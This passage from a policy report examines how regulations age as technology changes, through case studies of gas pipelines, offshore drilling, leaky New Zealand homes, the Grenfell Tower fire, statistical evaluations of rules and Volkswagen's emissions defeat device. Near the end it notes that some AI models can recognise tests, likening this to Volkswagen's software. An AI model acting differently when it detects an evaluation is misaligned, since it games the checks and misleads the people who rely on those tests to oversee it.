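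These difficulties were greatest in local gas distribution, to which Congress extended integrity management in 2006. About 600 of the roughly 1,500 distribution systems in the United States serve fewer than 1,000 customers each. The small operators average fewer than two dozen employees, most of them technicians and administrators, which helps explain why many of these operators would rather have been told what to install.

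PHMSA simplified the requirements for these utilities and supported a computer program called SHRIMP, short for Simple, Handy, Risk-Based Integrity Management Plan. Utilities enter information about their pipes, and the program ranks the risks and suggests how to address them. State inspectors received an 11-page form for checking the resulting plans, while the manual for large interstate lines runs to 132 pages. Inspectors use the form mostly to verify that the right documents exist. For the smallest companies, a regulation meant to make each company think about its own system had turned back into something like a checklist.

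The rules for larger operators have also become more specific. PHMSA adopted integrity management after disasters in the 1990s made its technical rules seem inadequate. San Bruno and other accidents then led to calls for rules aimed at particular dangers, and the agency proposed instructions on validating risk models and deciding which defects to repair first. Some industry representatives complained that integrity management was becoming "prescriptive". It seems that a management-based standard can avoid going out of date and still need frequent amendment, because regulators keep finding that firms have not done the thinking it requires.

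The 2026 rule will probably rely more on inspectors than the permit system did. Under that system, PHMSA reviewed every application before an operator could keep its old pressure. Under the new option, the operator compares its own pipe with the criteria and notifies PHMSA. The NTSB asked how PHMSA would apply the same scrutiny to many more places. PHMSA replied that it had strengthened the integrity management rules in 2022 and had learned from two decades of permits which pipe was suitable.

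### Offshore wells and platforms

Offshore technology changed faster as drilling moved into deeper water, while most US offshore rules still dealt with particular devices and procedures. In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and about five million barrels of oil escaped. A national commission concluded that hundreds of pages of technical requirements could not adequately address the risks of the industry's new methods.

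The 2016 well-control rule on centring the casing was part of the response. It lets operators choose the device, but requires only "adequate centralization" and gives no figure for what is adequate. An operator that uses the conventional device can cite the industry standards that recommend it, while one with a new device presumably has to persuade an official that it works. The same regulations still had a detailed table of requirements for setting and cementing casings, so the freedom applied to only one step of the job.

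US law also requires new offshore operations to use the "best available and safest technologies" that are economically feasible. The government has to decide which technologies those are, so the requirement keeps up with technology only if officials keep their decisions current. When the Transportation Research Board reported in 2018, the offshore regulator's new process for making those decisions had produced only a small number of candidates for further review.

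The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* cautions that events that can precede a disaster, such as near misses, may not be closely enough related to major accidents to support an enforceable limit on their number. That leaves regulators with few measurable results to require, which helps explain why they turned to management systems.

The United States began requiring these systems offshore six months after Deepwater Horizon, more than four years after the regulator first proposed them. At first, companies audited themselves. Officials found that many had adopted standardised programmes and cared more about the documents than about applying the programmes, so the regulator required independent audits. It lacked the capacity to accredit the auditors and gave that task to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's own association.

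Britain had gone further two decades earlier. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, an official inquiry recommended replacing detailed technical regulation with a system modelled on Norway's. Each offshore installation now needs a safety case, a document in which the operator explains what could cause a major accident there and how it will control those risks. The operator must get the document accepted by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). An operator that then fails to follow the document is in breach of the regulations.

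The operator must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". What is practicable changes as equipment improves, so the standard can become stricter without new legislation. The operator must review its safety case every five years and after significant events, such as a change of ownership. A company with a new method can revise the document and make its argument to HSE, without waiting for the government to rewrite an industry-wide rule.

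Britain kept some prescriptive elements. HSE's guidance on evacuation by sea, for example, calls for enclosed motor-driven lifeboats with places for 150 percent of the people on board, unless the operator can justify an alternative. This gives companies a clear answer if they want one, and the exception works like an equivalency clause for those with a better idea.

The safety case needs a lot of skilled labour. HSE's offshore division had about 125 staff for some 320 installations, or one for every two or three. The US regulator had about 250 inspectors and reviewing engineers for 2,100 platforms, or roughly one for every eight. American inspections usually lasted a few hours, while British teams of specialists stayed for two or three days. HSE bills operators for much of this work, including safety case reviews, but a regulator with enough money would still have to find the specialists.

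Safety cases are also harder for outsiders to check. Union officials said North Sea workers were uneasy at first because they were used to clear rules and feared they couldn't evaluate a company's risk plan. The law now requires operators to consult workers. HSE does not release approved safety cases to the public. They typically run to several hundred pages, and even the Transportation Research Board's committee could not review one.

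### Prescriptions that have lasted

Some prescriptive rules have aged well. The best example is the requirement for cathodic protection, an electric current that keeps buried steel from corroding. The 2026 rule still depends on it. Operators that choose the new option must have test stations no more than half a mile apart and survey the protection closely at least every seven years.

The requirement has lasted partly because the rules around it are more flexible. Operators may use any coating that sticks to the steel, resists cracking and damage, and works with the current. Some coatings shield the pipe from the current, so if the regulator had specified the current but not how coatings must perform, an operator could have complied with both rules and still lost the protection by using a new coating.

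Call-before-you-dig systems, which let excavators find out where pipes are before they start work, have also held up. PHMSA requires all pipeline operators to take part in one. The danger is that someone digs without knowing a pipe is there, and new pipe materials or inspection tools don't change that.

In other cases, uniformity is itself the benefit. US offshore rules specify that signs warning of hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, must have black lettering on a high-visibility yellow background. A company could design an equally noticeable sign, but workers move between platforms that belong to different companies, and they are safer if the warning looks the same on all of them.

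## Building codes: New Zealand's leaky homes and the Grenfell Tower fire

England and New Zealand both replaced detailed building rules with short statements of what a building must achieve, England in 1985 and New Zealand in 1993. Builders in both countries then adopted new kinds of exterior wall. Tens of thousands of New Zealand homes let in water and began to rot, and in 2017 a fire that spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The requirements still made sense for the new walls, but people could no longer reliably judge whether a wall met them.

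### New Zealand's performance code

Until the late 1980s, New Zealand councils prescribed how to build a house. Their by-laws drew on national standards, which each council could amend, and their inspectors were typically retired builders. The economist Brian Easton (2010) writes in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* that mistakes happened but didn't spread far, because the trade learned from them. Builders disliked the differences between councils, and a 1986 review found that the system was expensive and left little room for cheaper methods. May (2004) describes the reform that followed, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, as part of a wider effort to make citizens less dependent on the state.

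The Building Act 1991 led to a single national code, in force from 1 January 1993. The code required a house's structure to last 50 years and its cladding, the outer covering of the walls, to last 15. Walls and roofs had to keep water out. A builder could comply by following an "acceptable solution", a design that the new Building Industry Authority had approved. Otherwise, as Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the builder could propose an "alternative solution" and support it with tests, expert advice or a comparison with approved documents. The acceptable solutions therefore worked like a prescriptive standard, with the right to propose an alternative serving as a kind of equivalency clause.

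A former architect recalls in the trade magazine Building Today that the original acceptable solution for outside walls dealt briefly with three types of cladding and had nothing useful on windows. Its drafters meant it for simple buildings and assumed that architects would design anything more ambitious from the performance requirements.

The Act also let an owner hire a private certifier to do the checking instead of the council, which had to accept the certifier's certificate. May notes that the Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction, which was unusual.

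### How the houses came to leak

From the mid-1990s, a Mediterranean style of house became popular, partly because it fitted more floor space onto an expensive plot. These houses had no eaves and often had balconies enclosed in the same cladding as the walls. The cladding was a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. Builders commonly fixed it straight onto the timber frame, without a drainage cavity, the gap that lets water run out. From 1995, the timber was often untreated.

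New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives much of its heavy rain into cracks and joints. Once water got behind the cladding, it couldn't drain away, so it soaked the frame.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) point out in *Weathertight buildings* that the industry adopted the new style and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept older houses dry, but nobody decided to build a house with all these weaknesses. The timber is the clearest case. Builders had used treated timber to keep out wood-boring insects, but Easton notes that the treatment also helped to seal the wood against water, which was an unplanned benefit.

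The people who approved the plans had little to guide them. The Hunn Report, an official investigation, found that the code lacked detail on moisture from outside and that there were no approved methods for dealing with weathertightness. The system for certifying branded cladding products was also inadequate. According to May, neither councils nor private certifiers could tell how well an unfamiliar wall would perform, and some councils were reluctant to be strict because they wanted development. May describes "a race to the bottom" in which a developer could choose a lenient council and then use either that council or a private certifier.

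The damage was slow to show. The first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national scandal only in 2002. Zuccollo and Hensen suggest that even a builder who found a leak would probably have blamed and replaced one faulty part instead of questioning the whole design. Canada had seen similar failures slightly earlier, but few people in New Zealand knew about them.

### What the leaks cost

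In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 were leaky. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes, which would cost NZ$11.3 billion to fix in 2008 prices. Easton cites estimates of up to NZ$33 billion, based on 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each. PricewaterhouseCoopers' central estimate is about NZ$270,000 per home, so the two totals differ mainly because they assume different numbers of leaky homes. Neither total includes illness or distress.

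Layton argues that even the lower figure greatly overstates the cost of changing the code, because some homes would presumably have leaked under the old rules too. Inflation also matters, since NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices was NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and most of the repairs came many years after the reform. Zuccollo and Hensen report that, after such adjustments, Layton arrived at a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion, which a productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year would have offset. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it doesn't establish that the gain occurred, but it does mean that the repair bill alone isn't enough to determine whether the reform was a mistake.

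The repair costs also fell on the wrong people. Builders, designers and councils were jointly liable, so any of them could end up paying the others' share. Many of the companies no longer existed by the time owners sued, so the councils had to pay. Liability does little to deter a company that can close before the rot appears. Central government eventually offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs, and councils that joined the scheme another quarter, for owners who agreed not to sue either of them.

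### Why the code failed

May uses the episode to illustrate a lack of accountability. The Hunn Report had concluded that builders became free to choose their own designs without having to answer for how those designs performed. A 2009 government review later supported this, finding that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the council was. If accountability was the main problem, a performance standard can work as long as somebody has to guarantee the result. Both official investigations accordingly favored keeping the performance-based approach.

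Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, puts more weight on lost knowledge. Under the old rules, building methods changed gradually, and the industry learned what worked by trial and error. The new code allowed much bigger changes. It also displaced the institutions that had gathered this experience, and nothing replaced them. Mumford suggests using expert judgement better and treating new technologies openly as experiments. If neither is possible, he thinks it may be necessary to go back to trial and error where the risks are high, and accept slower innovation.

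Zuccollo and Hensen see uncertainty as the central problem. Builders did not know how likely the new designs were to fail, and buyers assumed that official approval meant the house was watertight. Zuccollo and Hensen's history also complicates Mumford's account, because the industry did move towards the leaky house in small steps. Trial and error works only if errors show up before the next trial, but rot can take years to appear, so the old by-laws may have been safer mainly because they slowed change.

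Zuccollo and Hensen also call for "durable" regulation, but they use the word more narrowly than this report does. They want rules that include a plan for large losses concentrated on one group of people. Without such a plan, they argue, politicians will compensate the victims and rewrite the law, even if it did more good than harm. Easton similarly complains that nobody seems to have asked what a homeowner should do if the cladding fell off after 14 years.

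The columnist in Building Today gives the industry's reply that no leaky building complied with the code. This is almost true by definition, since the code required walls to keep water out and any wall that leaked had therefore breached it. He also challenges anyone to find a cladding without a cavity in the code documents from before 2004. But councils and certifiers had approved these walls as compliant, and the code gave them no reliable way to tell in advance which walls would leak.

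Parliament replaced the Act in 2004. Mumford describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Councils now need accreditation to approve building work. Private firms may also apply, but when Layton wrote, 69 councils and no private firms were accredited. Builders now install the same kind of cladding over a cavity.

### England's rule on fire and outside walls

The reform in England and Wales cut the building regulations from 306 pages to 25. Under requirement B4(1), external walls had to "offer adequate resistance to the spread of fire over the walls", taking account of the building's height, use and position. Parliament and ministers later changed the wording, at one point removing "adequate" and then restoring it, but the requirement could still apply to walls of any material.

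The requirement for walls did not define what was adequate, so the government published Approved Document B, which describes ways to comply. Builders could use other methods if the wall still met the requirement. But under the Building Act 1984, a builder could cite following the guidance as evidence in their favour in court, and departing from it could be used as evidence against them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) found that, as a result, many designers, contractors and inspectors stopped thinking about the requirement itself and treated the guidance as "a de facto prescriptive code".

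On tall buildings, the guidance called for an outer surface rated Class 0. From 2002 it also accepted a European rating, Class B. A material that hardly burns could qualify for Class 0 on that basis alone. Other products had to pass two small tests:

- For the fire propagation test, a technician fixes a sample 225 millimetres square to the front of a small furnace and heats its face for 20 minutes. The hotter the gases in the chimney, compared with those from a reference board that doesn't burn, the higher the score. Class 0 allows an overall score of 12 at most.
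- For the surface spread of flame test, a hot panel heats a longer sample from one end, and the technician records how far flames travel along it in ten minutes.

Researchers had developed these tests for wall and ceiling linings, where the danger is that a small fire will quickly spread through a room. A fire on the outside of a tower is much larger, and it can reach the edges of panels and the cavities behind them. The tests were especially misleading for the panels on Grenfell Tower, which had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In the furnace test, the aluminium can shield the plastic so that it melts and flows away without catching fire. The chimney then stays cool, and the panel gets a good score.

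An older, cruder rule would have kept out such panels without anyone having to predict how they would burn, though it might also have kept out some safe ones. Under the national regulations of 1965, a product with a combustible base could count as Class 0 only if its exposed face had a non-combustible layer at least an eighth of an inch (about 3.2 millimetres) thick. A typical aluminium panel on the British market in 1998 had skins of 0.5 millimetres. The 1972 regulations dropped the minimum thickness and relied on a test instead. They still required a surface bonded to another material to be tested together with it, but the 1985 guidance omitted that wording.

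### Twenty-six years of warnings

In 1991 a fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool whose plastic cladding had a Class 0 rating. Nobody died. Investigators from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, apparently assumed that Class 0 meant non-combustible. In their report, they recommended better barriers inside the wall and did not question the panels.

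Three years later, BRE's Raymond Connolly set fire to ten full-scale cladding systems, eight of them with Class 0 plastic sheets. Flames spread widely over the sheets in nearly every arrangement and often reached the top of the test rig. He concluded that the small-scale tests did not reflect the danger of a complete wall.

After a fatal fire in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding should either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. The government department responsible for building rules added the full-scale test to its guidance in 2000, but still let builders use Class 0 instead.

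The full-scale test, which later became a British Standard, was a much better proxy. It uses a wall at least eight metres high, with its insulation and cavities in place, and a timber fire at the base imitates flames coming out of a window. The wall fails if, within 15 minutes, the temperature five metres above the opening stays more than 600°C above its starting level for 30 seconds. However, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry got the impression that the test's designers had agreed on these limits in discussion, without data or calculations. The result applies only to the exact wall tested, but manufacturers used it to market individual products. One manufacturer rigged its test by hiding fire-resistant boards in the wall.

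In 2001 BRE ran the test on a wall with aluminium and polyethylene panels. The wall exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes, the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff had to stop the test. The same panel had passed the tests for Class 0. BRE also tested eleven products sold as Class 0, and only four achieved the rating.

The department did not publish these results, warn the industry or find out how many buildings had such panels. The Inquiry found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and thought officials had set the results aside and forgotten them. Two of those officials, Anthony Burd and Brian Martin, told the Inquiry that putting the panels on a tall building would have broken a legal requirement, B4(1), anyway. Martin also accepted that the government's own guidance on the law appeared to allow it.

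Officials tried to close the gap. In 2005 a fire spread up a block in Salford over aluminium panels with polystyrene cores, and the next edition of the guidance restricted "filler material" as well as insulation. Burd and Martin said they had meant this to cover the cores of panels. But they added the term at the last minute, without consultation, and the department did not explain it publicly before the Grenfell fire. The Inquiry concluded that an ordinary reader would not have understood the term to include panel cores. The same edition left out an earlier warning that a wall with a Class 0 surface could still be dangerous.

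By early 2016 the department knew that some people in the industry feared these panels were routinely used on tall buildings. Class 0 remained in the guidance until after the Grenfell Tower fire in June 2017, 26 years after the Knowsley Heights fire.

### Obsolete or neglected

New materials made Class 0 a poor proxy, but they don't explain why it remained in use for so long afterwards. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry blamed "decades of failure" by the government and the construction industry. It found that the department was complacent and had left fire safety guidance to one relatively junior official. In the years before the fire, the department was so committed to deregulation that it delayed or ignored matters affecting people's safety. The Inquiry also found that manufacturers had deceived customers about how their products burned, and that the bodies certifying those products had failed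 to check.

Commercial interests probably mattered too. Before the department added European ratings to the guidance in 2002, its consultants had advised that matching Class 0 with the stricter Class A2 would severely limit the choice of materials. The department chose Class B, which the Inquiry describes as a compromise between fire safety and avoiding market distortion. Four of the 35 Class 0 products in the consultants' study could not reach even Class B.

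The broad requirement worked better than the guidance. According to the trade magazine Inside Housing, the Inquiry's chairman found in the first phase that the tower's exterior had breached the regulations, but he did not rule on whether it followed the guidance.

The government first responded to the fire with more prescriptive rules. It banned panels with ordinary polyethylene cores on buildings of any height, and materials below Class A2 in the outside walls of buildings over 18 metres. To qualify for Class A2, a material must be tested for either how much heat it gives off when completely burned or how it behaves in a furnace at 750°C, which makes it much harder to hide a plastic core behind a metal face.

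Rewriting the guidance has taken longer. By February 2026, a consultation on Approved Document B had slipped from autumn 2025 to summer 2026. It had opened by 20 May, according to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), but the resulting proposals are not due until 2027, ten years after the fire. In February 2026, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026) listed 12 of the Inquiry's 61 outstanding recommendations as complete. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists 30 completed recommendations.

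### Guidance that becomes the real rule

The two countries' codes failed in different ways. New Zealand's officials mostly didn't know how the new walls would perform, and its inspectors had no good test for them, so nobody could properly check compliance. England had precise tests, and an inspector who asked for proof would receive a certificate, but a wall could pass the tests and still be deadly. The government there had been collecting evidence against the tests since 1991, but officials didn't use what they knew about how the walls would perform.

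Both countries also found that people prefer specific instructions to a general goal. A builder who follows official guidance saves time and has some protection if things go wrong, and an inspector can approve the work without defending a personal judgement. New Zealand has moved further in this direction since 2004. The Building Today column complains that detailed compliance documents have overwhelmed the performance code, and that designers and councils increasingly treat them as the norm. If most people follow the guidance, the system will become outdated when the guidance does, even if the goal behind it remains current.

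The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that every section of the English guidance warn that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. This is worth doing, but England has already tried a similar warning. The 1992 and 2000 editions both warned that combustible materials in the outside walls of tall buildings could be dangerous even if the surface met the guidance. Despite this warning, the industry was using aluminium and polyethylene panels by the time of the 2001 test.

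The Inquiry also recommended that the guidance tell builders to have a qualified fire engineer calculate, for each building, how fast a fire is likely to spread and how long everyone needs to get out. It decided against suggesting acceptable figures because every building is different. These calculations should handle new materials better than a fixed rating, but they require enough competent engineers. The UK government expects new university courses to begin in 2027 and plans to introduce legislation to regulate the profession between 2027 and 2029.

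## What statistical studies of regulation have measured

People investigated the leaky homes and Grenfell Tower because something had gone badly wrong, so those histories can't show how often each kind of rule succeeds. Statistical studies can give a better estimate by comparing plants or products covered by a rule with others that aren't. Only a few have done this for the kinds of rule discussed here, and the best known concern management-based standards. These studies provide some evidence that such standards reduced harm, but very little about how well any form of rule works when technology changes.

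### Toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Each plant had to review its processes and set its own goals and procedures, but the laws did not require a specific reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, treated these laws as a natural experiment. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those subject to the laws with the rest.

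The plants under the laws cut their total pounds of toxic releases more than the other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by replacing a toxic solvent instead of capturing its fumes. The comparison group matters because reported releases were falling nationwide, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all of that decline as an effect of the laws.

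However, the states chose whether to adopt the laws. Voters in some states might have become less tolerant of pollution and pushed legislators to pass a planning law and factories to clean up at the same time. Following the same plants for years controls for lasting differences between them, such as their industry, but not for public pressure that grew around the time the law passed.

The data can also overstate declines in pollution, because plants report their own releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and only for chemicals they handle in more than a threshold amount. If a plant just above the threshold releases 500 pounds of a chemical, then cuts its use by 2 percent and drops below the threshold, its real releases fall to about 490 pounds, but its reported releases can fall to zero. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), an EPA progress report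 on the same research project, estimates that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law.

This doesn't mean that 40 percent of Bennear's result is spurious, because plants in other states faced similar thresholds and some of the error should cancel out in the comparison. Monitoring can also bias the figures in the other direction. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Even accurate figures in pounds are only a proxy for risk, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others.

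### Contaminated food

*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) comes closer to measuring harm itself. It applies difference-in-differences to federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to study a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for juice processors. The rule required processors to identify where contamination could occur and control it at those points, a method known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP).

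The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that illnesses from juice fell from 1,000 a year to 400, while illnesses from a similar food outside the rule fell from 1,000 to 850. Juice illnesses fell by 600 but would probably have fallen by 150 without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is 450 fewer illnesses a year. Minor and Parrett estimated that the real juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

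This is good evidence that the rule helped, but weaker evidence that planning itself did. The juice rule also includes a performance standard, which requires treatment that reduces the most dangerous microbes 100,000-fold. A study of the whole rule can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the treatment.

Results for other foods are less encouraging. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of these rules, reports that the US Department of Agriculture admitted it could not predict how much illness an earlier HACCP rule would prevent. The department instead calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced foodborne illness by 14 to 17 percent. A study four years later concluded that the costs could "plausibly exceed" the benefits. Oklahoma State University Extension's *FSMA Preventive Controls for Human Food* recounts that when critics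 complained that the FDA had not quantified the benefits of a broader food-planning rule, the agency replied that independent studies of such systems were lacking. The FDA's economists expected that rule to cost domestic processors about $3 billion over ten years.

### Gas pipelines

The pipeline evidence is the most relevant to catastrophes. The integrity management rule, which requires inspections and repairs, took effect for gas transmission lines in February 2004. NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) examined incidents from the ten years before the rule and the ten years after. It focused on "significant" incidents, which killed or hospitalized someone or cost at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

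The rate of significant incidents rose from 0.13 a year per 1,000 miles before the rule to 0.19 after it. The average number of incidents rose from 38 a year to 57, while the network grew by only 2 percent. The increase is too large to be due to chance, and taken alone it suggests that the rule failed or even did harm.

The NTSB came to the milder conclusion that the rate had been rising before 2004 and then levelled off. Extending a straight line fitted to the yearly counts from 1994 to 2003 gives about 67 incidents a year over the following decade. The rule's first ten years had about 18 more incidents a year than the decade before, but about 10 fewer than the extended trend. Nobody knows whether that trend would have continued, and changing prices may also have pushed more incidents over the cost threshold.

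The national figures are in any case a poor test, because only about 7 percent of the mileage lies in the "high consequence areas" that the rule covers. Comparing those areas with the rest of the network makes more sense. But operators only began reporting the covered mileage separately in 2010, so the comparison has no "before". The NTSB's counts for 2010 to 2013 give these rates:

| Cause of incident | Covered areas: incidents | Covered areas: yearly rate per 1,000 miles | Elsewhere: incidents | Elsewhere: yearly rate per 1,000 miles |
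|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrosion, or failure of the pipe material or a weld | 5 | 0.06 | 95 | 0.09 |
| All other causes | 37 | 0.46 | 238 | 0.21 |
| Total | 42 | 0.52 | 333 | 0.30 |

The higher total in covered areas is to be expected, because the rule applies to areas where the danger is greater. These areas have more people and buildings, so an accident there is more likely to hurt someone or cost enough to be reportable.

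The NTSB concluded that integrity management had kept corrosion and material failures low, but found no evidence that incidents in covered areas had declined overall. The first conclusion rests on very few failures. Corrosion and material failures made up 12 percent of incidents in covered areas and 28 percent elsewhere, mostly because covered areas had many other incidents. At the rate seen elsewhere, the covered pipe would have had about seven such failures instead of five. Even at that rate, chance would produce five or fewer about a third of the time. The real benefit could be larger, since a failure near houses is more likely to be recorded, but there are too few failures here to establish it.

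Operators also had until December 2007 to inspect the riskiest half of the covered pipe and until December 2012 to inspect the rest. For much of the "after" period, therefore, they had not yet inspected some of the covered pipe under the rule.

### Ten quiet years

Disasters are harder to study statistically than minor incidents, which are at least common enough to count. Significant incidents on gas transmission lines killed 24 people in the decade before the rule and 15 in the decade after, but 12 of the earlier deaths came from the Carlsbad explosion of 2000. If nobody had been camping near that explosion, the totals would have been 12 before and 15 after, and the pipelines would have appeared to become more dangerous.

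A simple calculation shows how little a quiet period proves. If disasters strike independently and happen once in 20 years on average, the chance of none in ten years is

e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61

Now suppose that a new rule halves the risk, to one disaster in 40 years. The chance of a quiet decade rises to

e^(−10/40) ≈ 0.78

A decade without a disaster is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under a rule that halves the risk as under a useless one. An evaluator would need 60 years without a disaster before the chance of such a record under the old risk fell to 5 percent. Even if the rule had halved the risk, the chance of 60 years without a disaster would be only 22 percent. Few technologies stay the same for that long, so the early decades of data might describe equipment no longer in use.

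The timing of new rules adds a bias. Governments often regulate after an unusually bad accident or run of accidents, and the years that follow tend to be better whatever anyone does. A comparison that starts with the disaster will therefore make almost any response look more effective than it was.

When events are scarce, researchers can pool data from many similar sites. Twenty plants that each have a disaster every 20 years will together produce about one a year. This works for long-established industries with a lot of similar equipment, but is doubtful when the sites differ or keep changing. Researchers can also count near misses and other warning signs. The National Academies think such data could help regulators follow the effects of their rules, even where the data can't support an enforceable limit. The US offshore regulator has had government statisticians set up a confidential near-miss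 reporting system, partly hoping to find events that could serve as proxies.

Without such data, evaluators rely on judgement. *Assessing risk effectiveness and benefits in transportation regulation* notes that analysts often depend on engineers or other experts to link a rule to its intended result, and that some goals, such as a better "safety culture", may have no agreed measure. This problem is greatest for management-based standards. The Transportation Research Board points out that firms would find it particularly hard to show a lower risk of major accidents.

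Statistical evidence on management-based rules is likely to be weakest where the theoretical case for them is strongest. In the EPA progress report's theoretical model, these rules are most cost-effective where firms vary widely, regulators would need a great deal of information to write other rules, and the risk is uncertain or hard to measure. That last condition also makes the rules' effects hard to study. Bennear could test the effect of the planning laws she studied because someone had counted the pounds of chemicals.

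### Mixed rules and missing comparisons

Even with plenty of accidents to count, it would be difficult to attribute an improvement in safety to a particular form of rule. Regulators usually combine several forms, as the FDA did for juice. Firms may also already be doing much of what a new rule requires. According to the National Academies, many international drilling contractors already ran safety management systems to satisfy other countries when the United States made such systems compulsory offshore. Only the improvement on those existing systems would count as a benefit of the American rule. Comparing countries doesn't solve this, because they differ in many other ways.

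Bennear and Coglianese noted in The Regulatory Review that almost no studies compare a prescriptive standard with a performance standard for the same hazard. They did find more studies of pollution taxes and tradable permits, which generally confirm that taxes and permits achieve results more cheaply than uniform limits. But Bennear and Coglianese classify all three as performance standards, and the research is mainly about cost. In 2018 the National Academies still found systematic research on the different forms of regulation lacking, and described claims about their merits as "too often anecdotal".

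Newer work has not shown whether planning rules work better than good prescriptive or performance standards. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation of AI, and the results they cite are from Bennear and from Minor and Parrett. Both studies compare a planning rule with having no such rule, not with another kind of standard.

### Whether a rule worked and whether it lasted

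A rule can reduce harm for ten years and then become useless when the technology changes, or stay relevant for decades without ever doing much good. To measure durability, a study would have to estimate a rule's effect before and after a technical change. To compare how long different forms of rule last, it would have to do this for at least two forms facing the same change. None of the studies described here was designed that way. The juice study covers a single rule over about a decade and was not intended to test it against new processing methods.

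Bennear's work has some bearing on how long the effects of regulation last. The National Academies cite it, among other research, when they warn that required planning can become mere paperwork. But this could happen even in a factory that never changed its equipment, so it need not be a result of technological change.

The NTSB study comes closest, because it covers which inspection methods operators chose while better tools were spreading. Integrity management allows several methods, including direct assessment, in which operators survey a line from above ground and dig it up at selected points to look for corrosion. Operators had to report earlier inspections for five of the pipe failures that occurred in covered areas from 2010 to 2013. None of the five pipes had had an in-line inspection. Operators had used direct assessment on four of them, but only one of those four failed from corrosion.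 The other three had defects that direct assessment is not meant to find, but that an in-line tool or a pressure test might have revealed.

At least three of the five pipes could not accommodate an in-line inspection tool. Five failures are too few to support a general conclusion, but they are consistent with the NTSB's other evidence. Among significant incidents on pipe that could have accommodated the tools without much difficulty, operators had used them in 60 percent of cases on interstate lines but only 12 percent on lines within a single state. The rule allowed operators to use better technology but did not require it. The NTSB proposed a partly prescriptive remedy, recommending that PHMSA stop accepting direct assessment as the only method of inspection.

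## Tests that stop measuring safety: diesel emissions and AI evaluations

Most of the pipes that failed after direct assessment had passed an inspection that could not have found their defects. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a test that measured the right thing, the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust, but for about seven years they emitted far more on the road than the US limit allowed. Their software detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended. Some AI models can now recognise tests too, which matters to any developer that promises to release only models that pass a test.

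### How Volkswagen passed

The US limit for these cars was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, under a separate rule from the 2007 limit for trucks. To check compliance, a laboratory put the car on rollers, and a driver followed a fixed, public schedule of speeds for about half an hour while instruments analysed the exhaust.

In September 2015 the EPA issued a violation notice describing how software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. The software compared the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure with the pattern of the official test, which is run on rollers, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. If the readings matched, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen later admitted in a US criminal case that its staff had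 realised they could not design a diesel that both met the limit and attracted enough customers.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013, when they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so it was possible to meet it on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed fix. It confessed only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. The software was in about half a million cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

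US law already banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, but the EPA needed a better way to catch them. It told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions drivers normally encounter, and it declined to say what those tests would be.

The European Union added a road test, compulsory for new models from September 2017. A car fitted with portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the countryside and on the motorway. At first, it could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. From 2020, new models could emit up to about 114 milligrams, 1.43 times the limit. The EU also introduced checks on cars already in use. The road test still covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car can behave differently outside them.

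### What made the fraud possible

The test was almost identical every time, so Volkswagen knew what to look for. The car could detect and respond to the test because a computer controlled the engine and already had the necessary sensor readings. And nobody routinely measured what cars emitted on the road. The scheme would have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing. The pressure test for pipelines is also well known, for example, but a steel pipe can't become stronger just for the four hours of the test.

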